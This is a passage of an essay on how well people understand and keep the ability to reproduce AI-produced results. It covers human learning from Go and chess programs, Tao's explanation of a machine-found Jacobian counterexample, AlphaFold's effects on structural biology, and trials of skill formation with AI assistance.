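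If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned to use something that nobody has put into words. The researchers describe the bishop concept only loosely and admit that it may not be clear what its examples have in common. The players pass part of de Regt's test, since they could recognise good moves without AlphaZero's calculations. But they would struggle with the examination described earlier, in which a person has to explain and defend what she knows.

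### What happened to human Go

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves that thousands of professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the study uses KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with the program's best move.

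The quality of play in Go changed little for 66 years. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and players gained access to similar programs. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and their novel moves improved. Before these programs appeared, a novel move was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than a familiar one, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.1 points.

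Players could have achieved this by memorising the program's moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* suggests that copying explains why human moves came to match AI moves much more often from 2017. Shin and colleagues tested how much of the improvement memorisation could explain. They removed the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by that stage almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

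These tests rule out simple memorisation as the full explanation, although players could still have memorised smaller patterns that recur in many positions. Evidence from South Korea makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement, which the tests alone do not establish. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that also summarises research on Go, reports that players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

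However, people have learned only a small part of what the programs can do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, reached 5,185. With a gap that large, even the best human player would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Go players improved without coming close to understanding everything the programs do, and the same may happen in other fields.

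Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, studied whether people keep using a strategy discovered by an AI once the AI is no longer present. Their 1,155 participants moved through networks of links that added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people dislike doing, to reach links worth 400 points each. In groups made up only of humans, one participant in 600 discovered it. In 15 other groups, the first of five generations included three AI players that had found the strategy in training. Later generations were all human, and each could watch and imitate players from the previous one.

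In nine of those 15 groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. Every network was new, so they must have learned a general rule. But only about 30 to 50 per cent of participants in each generation mentioned accepting losses when they described their approach. Some of the others may have left it out, but a community can apparently preserve a machine's discovery even when many of its members cannot explain it.

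Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a discovery spreads in this way if people would rarely find it alone, can learn it easily and can see that it works better. Their task met all three conditions by design. Participants saw each player's score before choosing whom to imitate, and the strategy was simple enough to state in one sentence. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would meet the first condition but not the second, because a person could not learn it by watching someone else for a few minutes.

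### From a formula to an idea

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows what it takes to turn a machine's answer into an explanation. Its formula fits on three lines. In the post on What's new, Tao calculates that 1,299 coefficients must be zero for it to work, although a polynomial of that size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Confirming that they are zero gives no hint of why, or of where to look for another example.

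Tao began by dividing the problem into parts. He wanted a rule that is reversible near every point, is not reversible as a whole, and has inputs that form ordinary three-dimensional space. As described earlier, multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives the first two properties, but the third takes more work.

Write the expressions as *az* + *bw* and *cz*² + *dzw* + *ew*². They involve five numbers, which is two too many. Doubling the first expression and halving the second leaves their product unchanged, so Tao removes this freedom by requiring that

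*a*²*e* − *abd* + *cb*² = 1.

This condition also prevents the two expressions from having a root in common. He then keeps only the pairs whose product contains *z*²*w* exactly once, which means that

*ad* + *bc* = 1.

Two equations in five unknowns usually describe a complicated curved shape rather than ordinary space. Here, if *a* is not zero, choosing *a*, *b* and *c* determines *d* and *e*. If *a* is zero, the equations reduce to *cb*² = 1 and *bc* = 1, so *b* and *c* must both be 1, while *d* and *e* can be anything. Either way, each value of *a* leaves two numbers free. Tao shows that these pieces fit together smoothly into three-dimensional space, which completes the counterexample.

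There are essentially three ways to choose the second condition, and only this one works. This is the step that Tao can justify by calculation but not with a satisfying geometric reason. His account therefore replaces more than a thousand coincidences with one, and a reader can see from it which parts of the construction she could change. That is how Gao could extend the construction to higher dimensions.

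*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, offers a more modest explanation of the counterexample. It uses some simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but leaves open why the coefficients have the values they do. A reader could rebuild the counterexample from Tao's explanation but not from this one.

### Ideas from machine-designed experiments

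Physicists have had mixed success in learning from the experiments that Mario Krenn's programs design. Krenn and Champion report that understanding a design usually takes weeks. They understood one from 2017, which revealed a new way to entangle photons. Entangled photons are particles of light whose measured properties are correlated in ways that classical physics cannot explain.

The researchers understood the answers sooner when Theseus, a program they introduced in 2021, presented them as simplified graphs. In one case they asked for an experiment that would entangle particles with two possible states and also signal when it had succeeded. They saw at once why the solution worked, and extended it to particles with more than two states. The physics was no easier, so part of the earlier difficulty must have come from how the answers were presented.

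The team could calculate the gravitational-wave designs by hand but could not explain them. This shows that simplification has limits, or at least that nobody has yet found the right simplification for these designs.

### Digestion time as an indicator

These cases suggest a simple indicator called digestion time, the time between when somebody verifies a result and when a person who did not produce it first publishes an explanation of it. For the Jacobian counterexample, it was about a day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) records that Alpöge announced the formula on 20 July and that others had checked it in Lean the same day. Tao posted his account on 21 July and noted that a geometric explanation already existed.

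The table applies the idea loosely, because in the two physics cases the people who explained the design were on the team that ran the program.

| Result | Time until people could explain it | What they still could not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | About a day | Why one condition works and the alternatives don't |
| Optics experiments designed by AI, before Theseus | Usually weeks | Varies by design |
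| A gravitational-wave detector with an extra ring | Months | Other designs from the same search |
| Two-colour theorem for Pythagorean triples | Ten years | Why the limit is 7,825 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Over two weeks and counting | Much of the arithmetic estimate |

The range, from a day to a decade, suggests that the indicator captures something real. It needs only two dates, so a registry could record it for thousands of results. But the last column shows that "explained" means something different each time. The account by Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues left the coefficients unexplained, yet it would have stopped the clock if it had appeared first. A registry should therefore record what each explanation leaves out, and restart the clock for the missing part.

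Average digestion time will mislead if it includes only results that people have already explained. Suppose a field verifies 100 results on the same day, and people explain 40 of them within a month and none of the others over the next year. The average for the explained results is less than a month, even though 60 results are still unexplained after a year. Reporting the share explained within a fixed period, here 40 per cent within a year, avoids this problem.

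A long digestion time can also mean that nobody tried to understand the result. The Jacobian conjecture was 87 years old and famous, so one of the world's best-known mathematicians wrote about the counterexample the next day. An obscure lemma might take an afternoon to understand, but ten years might pass before anyone tries. To separate difficulty from neglect, a field could pay specialists to explain a random sample of results each year and record the hours they need. The results would be getting harder to learn if the hours rose from year to year, while a rise in only the waiting time would mean the field needed more people or more interest.

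Even then, digestion time would miss what the grandmasters learned. At least one player can apparently use the bishop concept, but it would still count as undigested because nobody has published a full explanation of it. When knowledge takes the form of skill, testing people before and after they study the machine's examples is more informative than waiting for a written explanation.

### Will AI explainers close the gap?

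Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the counterexample and confirm some of his calculations. AI systems also drafted several of the accounts of the Riemann proof. If AI can explain results as quickly as it produces them, the backlog might never become serious.

Letovsky gives a reason for optimism. Any proof has many equivalent versions, and the first one an AI finds may be far from the clearest. A program could search for a better one, as his early work did for computer programs. Aryal mentions an existing tool that more than halves the length of proofs on competition problems while keeping them correct. Theseus and the Go programs are also reasons for optimism, since people learned from both and could then do more by themselves.

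The opposing view is that AI explainers will mostly give people a feeling of understanding. People already overestimate how well they understand things that have been explained to them, and an AI can produce a fluent explanation of any proof, at any level, as often as they ask. A reader who keeps asking for a simpler version until it makes sense may end up with one that leaves out the difficult part.

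New ideas are also hard to translate into familiar words. Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a concept in ordinary language will resemble concepts people already have, and that a truly new one may need a new term. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found signs of a mismatch between human concepts and those of a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. An explanation of this network's play in terms of controlling the centre would be easy to follow but might leave out what makes the moves good.

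The successes in chess and Go do not settle the question. Players learned by studying moves and then choosing their own, and they did worse if they had misunderstood. Someone who reads an AI's account of a proof gets no such correction unless she tries to use the idea or another person questions her. The optimistic view is therefore more convincing for explainers that make people solve problems than for those that only produce text.

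An experiment could distinguish the two views. Researchers would give mathematicians an unfamiliar AI-written proof and equal time to study it, and a randomly chosen half would also get an AI explainer. Everyone would rate their own understanding. A month later, without any AI, they would defend the proof to a specialist, look for a planted error and try the method on a new problem. If the explainer raised both the ratings and the test scores, it would be helping people understand what the AI found. If it raised only the ratings, the mathematicians would feel they understood the proof better without doing any better on the tests.

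## What has AlphaFold done to understanding in biology?

Biologists have worked with a powerful, largely unexplained predictor for longer than mathematicians have. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2 in July 2021, so there are now several years of records of how people have used it. Researchers have also tried to find out what AlphaFold2 has learned.

### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein can do, for example by limiting which other molecules fit into it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026). Biologists have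 found the shapes of fewer than one in 1,000 known proteins by experiment.

A computer cannot find a protein's shape by trying every possible one. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and testing them at 10¹³ a second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlphaFold2, which narrows the search with evidence from evolution. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where biologists deposit structures they found by experiment. For each new sequence, the program collects related sequences from other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a matching mutation in the other, so positions that change together across species are probably close together in the folded protein.

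Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict protein structures, using proteins whose structures biologists have worked out but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and the judges treat 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Until 2016, winning teams rarely averaged above 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. DeepMind published 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

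AlphaFold2 predicts only the final shape of a protein. Many people called this a solution to the protein-folding problem, but Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, point out that "folding" properly means the process by which a chain reaches its shape. Someone who understood that process could say which parts come together first, how quickly, and why some proteins misfold. Biologists also cannot extract a theory from the program, because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes, it does not explicitly derive the structure from one.

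### Have these programs learned physics?

A protein tends to settle into a shape with low energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold2 has learned an approximate way to score shapes by their energy, and needs related sequences mainly to know where to search. They tested this by giving the program a protein's sequence and one candidate shape, without the related sequences. The candidates ranged from nearly right to badly wrong. If the program had learned what makes a shape plausible, its confidence should have been higher for the better candidates.

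Across 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate shapes, the rank correlation between a score based on AlphaFold2's confidence and the candidates' true quality averaged 0.925, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A leading program built for this task reached 0.831, and a hand-designed energy formula reached 0.760. AlphaFold2 predicted shapes poorly when it had neither related sequences nor a candidate, so it could rank good shapes that it could not find by itself.

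This is strong evidence that AlphaFold2 can assess finished shapes, but weaker evidence that it has learned physics, because a program could also score well by detecting what real proteins usually look like. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely to mean any score that is best near the true structure.

Outeiral and colleagues tested whether programs that predict a protein's structure also predict how it folds. These programs assemble a structure in steps, which the researchers compared with laboratory measurements of how 170 proteins fold. One test was whether the steps showed if a protein folds all at once or passes through an intermediate stage. Given one protein of each kind, the best of seven programs told them apart about 67 per cent of the time, while a rule that used only the length of the chain did so 74 per cent of the time. The researchers had just one AlphaFold2 run per protein.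 On a different measure, the percentage of proteins classified correctly, AlphaFold2 scored 61 per cent and chain length scored 66 per cent.

A biologist who wants to know how a protein folds would learn little from these programs, though one could object that nobody designed the steps of their calculations to imitate folding. The two results are compatible, since Outeiral and colleagues suggest that the programs may model a protein's energy accurately near its final shape and poorly elsewhere.

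A more demanding test is to change the input so that the physically correct answer changes. Newer programs like AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein and a small molecule, such as a drug, fit together. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) used a protein with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that powers much of a cell's activity. They altered the 11 amino acids in contact with the ATP and ran AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on the altered protein. They also ran physics simulations to estimate whether the ATP would stay in the pocket.

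| Change to the pocket | Chance that ATP stays, by simulation | Where the programs put the ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | In the pocket |
| All 11 replaced by glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | In the pocket |
| All 11 replaced by a bulky, water-avoiding amino acid | 0% | Two programs left it fully in the pocket, and two moved it but kept it nearby |
| Each replaced by a very different amino acid | 0% | In the pocket |

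The glycine test is weaker evidence against the programs than it looks, because the simulation suggests that ATP would often stay in place. The last two tests are much stronger evidence, and some of the predictions had overlapping atoms. When Masters and colleagues repeated the alterations on a set of 285 protein–molecule pairs, AlphaFold 3 kept the molecule in place in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly. They suspect that the programs' database search is partly responsible, since it can still find the same related proteins after the pocket is ruined.

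The programs did respond to some chemical changes. When the researchers replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with more and more positive charge, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the molecule partly out of the pocket. In another test, the researchers blocked a sugar's binding points one at a time, and Chai-1 ejected the sugar after the first change. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the sugar stayed bound 81 per cent of the time after that change. Experts' intuitions about the right answer also need checking, ideally in a laboratory, because a simulation is itself a model.

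In *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026) collected 6,967 cases in which biologists had determined in the laboratory the structures of both a normal protein and a version with one amino acid changed. The correlation between the shape change AlphaFold 3 predicted at the mutation and the measured change was about 0.55. It fell to about 0.2 for the mutations that changed the shape most.

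Correlations often fall when researchers look only at extreme cases, so I would not read much into the drop alone. But Liu and colleagues also found that the shape change had a correlation of about 0.6 with a simple physical quantity, the change in how exposed that part of the protein is to water, and this correlation did not fall for the large changes. Calculating the change in exposure requires already having the mutant's structure, so biologists can use it to partly explain the shape changes but not to predict them. The program predicts small shape changes better than large ones, but it does not explain either.

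Another approach is to look inside the networks. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes work on protein language models, which learn from sequences alone, with no data on the chemical properties of amino acids. They nevertheless group amino acids by charge and by how poorly they mix with water. Researchers have also found internal features that correspond to active sites, the places where a protein does its chemical work. These findings show that the models have captured real biology that people already knew. *Navigating the landscape of protein folding and proteostasis*, a review of the field, still presents the discovery of new folding principles inside such models as a hope.

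### What biologists did with the predictions

Hill and Stein found no slowdown in the number of protein structures biologists deposited after 2021, which suggests that AlphaFold2 has not replaced experimental work. They counted 61,638 structures from 2017 to early 2024, after removing near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins. Biologists had collected the data for over 60 per cent of the latest structures after AlphaFold2's predictions came out, so they were not just finishing old projects.

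A steady count of new experimental structures does not prove that the experiments were still needed, because researchers tend to continue the work they trained for. But leading journals published the new structures at about the same rate as before. Experiments can also answer questions that AlphaFold2 usually cannot, such as what shape a protein takes when bound to a particular drug.

AlphaFold has changed how researchers determine protein structures by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the pattern this produces to the protein's shape. Working out the shape is easier if they can start from a similar structure. By early 2024, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the starting structures that researchers reported using for proteins with no similar experimental structure.

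This could make experiments a less independent check on AlphaFold if errors in the starting structure survive into the final one. The best evidence comes from Sun, Choi and Yin's *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026). They found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold2 fitted the X-ray data somewhat worse than others, but the difference disappeared when they compared structures whose original data had equal resolution. The fit was apparently worse because researchers had used AlphaFold2 on harder proteins, not because they did worse work with it. The deposit count still doesn't show how many of these structures researchers could have found without AlphaFold2.

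AlphaFold2 also affected which proteins people study. Hill and Stein treated its release as a natural experiment, because its predictions added little for proteins whose structures were already solved but a great deal for the rest. They compared how research on the two groups changed, leaving out papers about the structures themselves. Research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on the solved ones, and by 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. The estimate falls to between 7 and 17 per cent if a protein also counts as solved when the structure of a fairly distant relative is known.

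Sun and colleagues found a similar shift among the experimenters. Before AlphaFold2, the share of projects on new kinds of protein was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the old trend had continued. That estimate of the change is right only if the trend would have continued without AlphaFold2. Still, both studies are evidence against the narrowing of topics that many people expect from AI in science.

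Some of this research has produced understanding. Hill and Stein describe how the biochemist Andrea Pauli's group was studying how sperm and egg recognise each other in zebrafish. The group knew that a protein on the egg, called Bouncer, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions led them to suspect that three sperm proteins bind to Bouncer as a unit. One of the three had no known role in reproduction. The group then confirmed the idea with experiments, so they understood fertilisation better without having to understand how AlphaFold made its prediction.

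### Has it changed medicine?

The evidence for medical benefits is weaker. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers, laboratories and papers that built on AlphaFold2 with others in structural biology. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article, but researchers and laboratories that used it showed no significant increase in clinical citations. The doubling may therefore reflect which papers are linked to AlphaFold2, rather than a change in how useful researchers' work is to doctors.

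Hill and Stein studied an earlier stage, laboratory tests of whether potential drugs bind to a protein. They found no shift towards the previously unsolved proteins, although their estimate is imprecise and excludes tests that companies keep private. One explanation they offer is that a structure is not enough to start looking for a drug. Researchers also need to know what the protein does and how it contributes to a disease, and learning this may take years.

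Google DeepMind commissioned and supported the study by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, who work for the Innovation Growth Lab. The lab says it kept full control of the methodology. Google DeepMind (2025) cites the clinical result and calls the analysis "independent". That fairly describes who did the work, but readers should also know that Google DeepMind paid for it. The acknowledgements at the front of Hill and Stein's paper name no funder.

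The DeepMind-funded study also reports that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more protein structures than comparable researchers. This and Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of structures stayed flat could both be true. Sun and colleagues found that papers citing AlphaFold2 accounted for 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024. If those teams produced 45 per cent more than they would have otherwise, the field's total would rise by only about 7 per cent, which would be easy to miss. The researchers who adopted AlphaFold2 may also have produced more without it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge this possibility, and Hill and Stein cite work by Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2.

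### Do biologists read the confidence scores correctly?

AlphaFold2 attaches two kinds of confidence score to its predictions, so biologists have an unusually good opportunity to practise critical assessment. The first, pLDDT, estimates how accurately the program has placed each amino acid relative to its neighbours, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. *Fold or flop* gives the standard bands as very high (90 or more), high (70 to 90), low (50 to 70) and very low (below 50).

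The second score, predicted aligned error, estimates how far out of place one amino acid is likely to be relative to another, which may be in a distant part of the protein, so a low value is good. If a protein has two compact parts joined by a flexible link, every amino acid in both parts might have a pLDDT of 95 even though the predicted angle between the parts is little better than a guess. A reader who checked only pLDDT might conclude that the two parts touch. EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the predictions, warns that people who ignore predicted aligned error can misread how a protein's parts are arranged.

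I know of no experiment that has tested whether biologists interpret these scores correctly, though there is plenty of advice on doing so. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* advises authors to publish both scores with any new prediction, and *Present Impact of AlphaFold2 Revolution on Structural Biology* says that proper interpretation requires a solid background in the field. This advice suggests that experts worry about mistakes, but it doesn't show how often people make them.

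Sun and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Work on new proteins stopped declining mainly where pLDDT was high, as expected if researchers were paying attention to the score. But this could also have happened if nobody looked at the scores, because accurate predictions make better starting points for experiments, so more of those projects would succeed.

Someone who reads the confidence scores carefully would still accept some wrong predictions. A team led by Thomas Terwilliger compared predictions with experimental data, and the New Mexico Consortium's *Researchers Assess AlphaFold Model Accuracy* reports that about 10 per cent of the highest-confidence predictions had very substantial errors. If each of the 11 amino acids in a pocket like the one for ATP had an independent 10 per cent chance of being badly placed, all 11 would be right only 31 per cent of the time. Errors probably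 cluster, so the true figure should be higher, but a drug designer would still want to check. High confidence did not prevent errors on the altered pockets either. Among the pairs that AlphaFold 3 scored above 80, 42 to 52 per cent kept the molecule in its original position after the researchers had disrupted the pocket.

Researchers could run a direct, inexpensive test by showing biologists 20 predictions with their scores and asking which distances they would rely on in planning an experiment. Some proteins would have high pLDDT but a large predicted aligned error between their parts, to test whether biologists can read the scores. Others would have high confidence throughout but conflict with a laboratory result that the biologists were also shown, to test whether they would overrule the scores.

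### What outsiders can test

All of these tests require access to the program. Outeiral and colleagues could modify the other seven programs themselves, but DeepMind had to supply the AlphaFold2 runs because it had not released the necessary models. Masters and colleagues could run all four programs they tested, including Chai-1 and Boltz-1, which outside groups built as open alternatives to AlphaFold 3.

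If a company offered a successor to AlphaFold only through a website, outsiders could still submit altered pockets, but they could not look inside the program for known biology and might not be able to tell whether a test protein had been in its training data. If the company used the program only internally, outsiders could test only the results it chose to publish. Noble (2026) notes in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* that peer reviewers already cannot reproduce the AI models in the papers they assess and have to trust the papers' descriptions.

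### Scoring prediction, checking and comprehension separately

The judges at CASP grade a program's predictions by comparing each one with an experiment, so they do not need to know how the program works or how proteins fold. Biologists can catch a wrong prediction the same way. But they can test only a small sample of predictions, whereas mathematicians who use Lean as a similar outside check can have it examine every proof. At about 8,500 structures a year, the rate in Hill and Stein's count, testing 200 million predictions would take more than 20,000 years.

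Biologists have verified that AlphaFold2 is usually accurate on proteins like those in the sample, but they have not verified most of its individual predictions, which complicates the count of verified findings. If a field counted all 200 million predictions as verified, the share of its findings that people understand would fall almost to zero, even though nobody understood any less than before. It would be better to count only the predictions that somebody has tested and to report the program's error rate separately.

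How good a prediction is also depends on its purpose. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes a case in which tests on known examples suggested that AlphaFold2's structures were worse than experimental ones for working out how drug-like molecules bind. But when researchers used both kinds of structure to search for new molecules, they found about as many with each, and of similar quality.

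A single score for "understanding" would therefore hide a great deal. The table gives my own rough ratings for three questions discussed above.

| Question | Can AI predict it? | Have people checked? | Can people explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shape does a typical protein take? | Usually | A small sample | Only in general terms |
| How does a mutation that greatly changes a protein's shape alter it? | Poorly | Yes, in many cases | Partly |
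| How do zebrafish sperm and egg recognise each other? | It suggested the answer | Yes | Much better than before |

Biologists can also understand how a disease works without being able to make accurate predictions. In the case of sickle-cell disease, they worked out long before AlphaFold existed that a change to one amino acid makes haemoglobin clump together, which deforms red blood cells. An indicator based on predictive accuracy would not have captured this understanding.

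## Could researchers carry on without the AI?

A field's independence depends on what its members could still do if they lost the AI, which can differ from what they understand today. Without AlphaFold, biologists could still find protein structures by experiment, though more slowly. Mathematicians can check the proofs in OpenAI's October release without the model that wrote them, but they can't repeat the search that produced them, because OpenAI used an internal model.

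### The withdrawal test

A withdrawal test measures whether the research community could check, repeat and extend a given result if the AI system vanished, and what resources it would need to do so. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an all-knowing oracle and ask what would happen if someone withdrew it. They want mathematicians to be able to reproduce an AI-written proof without the AI and extend the proof's methods to new problems.

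Suppose an AI system analyses 10,000 patient records and finds that people who take a certain blood-pressure drug develop dementia less often. "Repeating" this result could mean any of these:

- **Re-running the analysis** means using the same code on the same records. It catches misreported numbers, and a technician could do it without understanding the study.
- **Repeating the study afresh** means collecting new records and writing a new analysis. It tests whether the finding holds for other patients.
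- **Reconstructing the reasoning** means working out why the AI compared these groups, why it excluded some patients, and what else could explain the difference. Someone who can do this could also design the next study.

A community may be able to do one of these without the others. Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but two weeks later nobody could reconstruct all of its reasoning.

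The time required matters because people could repeat almost any result if they had unlimited time. If an analysis takes an afternoon with AI and a specialist would need three months without it, the field could repeat a few such analyses but not hundreds. A useful measure would be the share of results that people could repeat without AI within a fixed time, such as 500 hours per result.

### What could people repeat before AI?

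Researchers have never been able to reproduce every result. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites the best-known figure, from a 2015 project in which psychologists repeated 100 published studies and only 36 per cent of the repeats gave a statistically significant result. It also cites a survey of about 1,500 scientists, over 70 per cent of whom had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment.

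A withdrawal test needs a baseline that records how many results researchers tried to repeat, how many attempts they could complete, and how long these took. Neither number quite provides this. The psychologists completed the 100 studies, so the 36 per cent mostly reflects how reliable the original findings were and how well the repeats could detect a real effect. It is little evidence of whether the psychologists could do the research. The survey counts scientists who had failed to repeat an experiment, not how many attempts fail, and a scientist who repeats many experiments will probably fail with one eventually.

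The classification of the finite simple groups shows that a field can lose capability for reasons other than AI. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, died in 1992, and many of the other specialists have since retired or died. Richard Lyons, Ronald Solomon and several colleagues have spent decades rewriting the proof as a series of books, so that mathematicians who never worked on the original can learn it. The computer-checked version from November 2026 guards against undetected errors in the proof, but it doesn't train anyone to replace the specialists.

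### Do people learn less when AI helps?

AI could make a research community less capable if newcomers never learn a skill or experts lose one. Companies' usage records reveal little about either. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that such records show people using the expertise they already have, not whether they are learning to do the work alone. Controlled experiments measure this more directly, but in narrower groups.

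*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, were allowed to use a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and explaining concepts.

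The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper gives 17 per cent) and was not significantly faster. The score gap was largest on questions about finding bugs, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the chatbot:

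| Use of the chatbot | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

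These differences are large, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning Trio, and might have done well with any tool.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the developer Goedecke questioned some readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people "slower and dumber". The trial doesn't prove anything that general. The quiz came minutes after a short task, the chatbot is now well out of date, and nobody tested whether the AI users caught up later. Shen and Tamkin did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which sells coding tools, so a commercial interest would have favoured the opposite result.

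Nobody appears to have repeated this trial exactly, but the comparison of coding agents and chatbots mentioned earlier comes closer to actually withdrawing the AI. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. The agent edited their code directly, while the chatbot supplied only short, generic snippets. The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own page without the agent, for example by adding a reset button.

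The agent's users understood their code less well than the chatbot's users did, but extended it at least as successfully. They had the advantage of starting with better code, which the agent had left them. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of each student's first page, the agent's users did worse. How well people cope after losing an AI therefore depends partly on what it leaves behind. A laboratory with excellent AI-written software might work normally for months without the AI, until it needed a change that nobody knew how to make.

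### Students who did worse, and students who did better

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with mathematics students at a Turkish high school. The randomized trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later test. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent, but students who used it scored the same on the test as those who had practised alone.

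The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later.

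Most of the students who used AI had asked it to explain things. The 9 per cent who only had it do the work submitted much better essays than students without AI, but wrote no better ones a week later when they had to work alone. This group was only a handful of people, who again chose their own approach. But the result is consistent with the Turkish results, where the harm disappeared when the chatbot did not give answers, and with *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment in which people improved less when AI help replaced their own reasoning.

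Averages across studies hide this difference. Contractor and Reyes calculate a modest average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, found no significant effect on learning. Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, describes an analysis of science and engineering education in which an apparent average gain disappeared after the researchers corrected for journals' preference for positive results. By contrast, Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports trials with 1,222 people in which those who had used AI did worse and gave up more often once they lost access to it.

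Researchers could easily end up using AI in the harmful way, because a doctoral student with a deadline has good reason to ask for a finished analysis and little reason to ask for hints. But none of these experiments followed people through years of scientific training, so nobody knows how much of the loss a student would make up by the time she ran her own laboratory. Heidari and Mohseni propose that early-career researchers do the skill-building parts of research without AI until senior colleagues judge them competent.

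### Do experts lose skills they already have?

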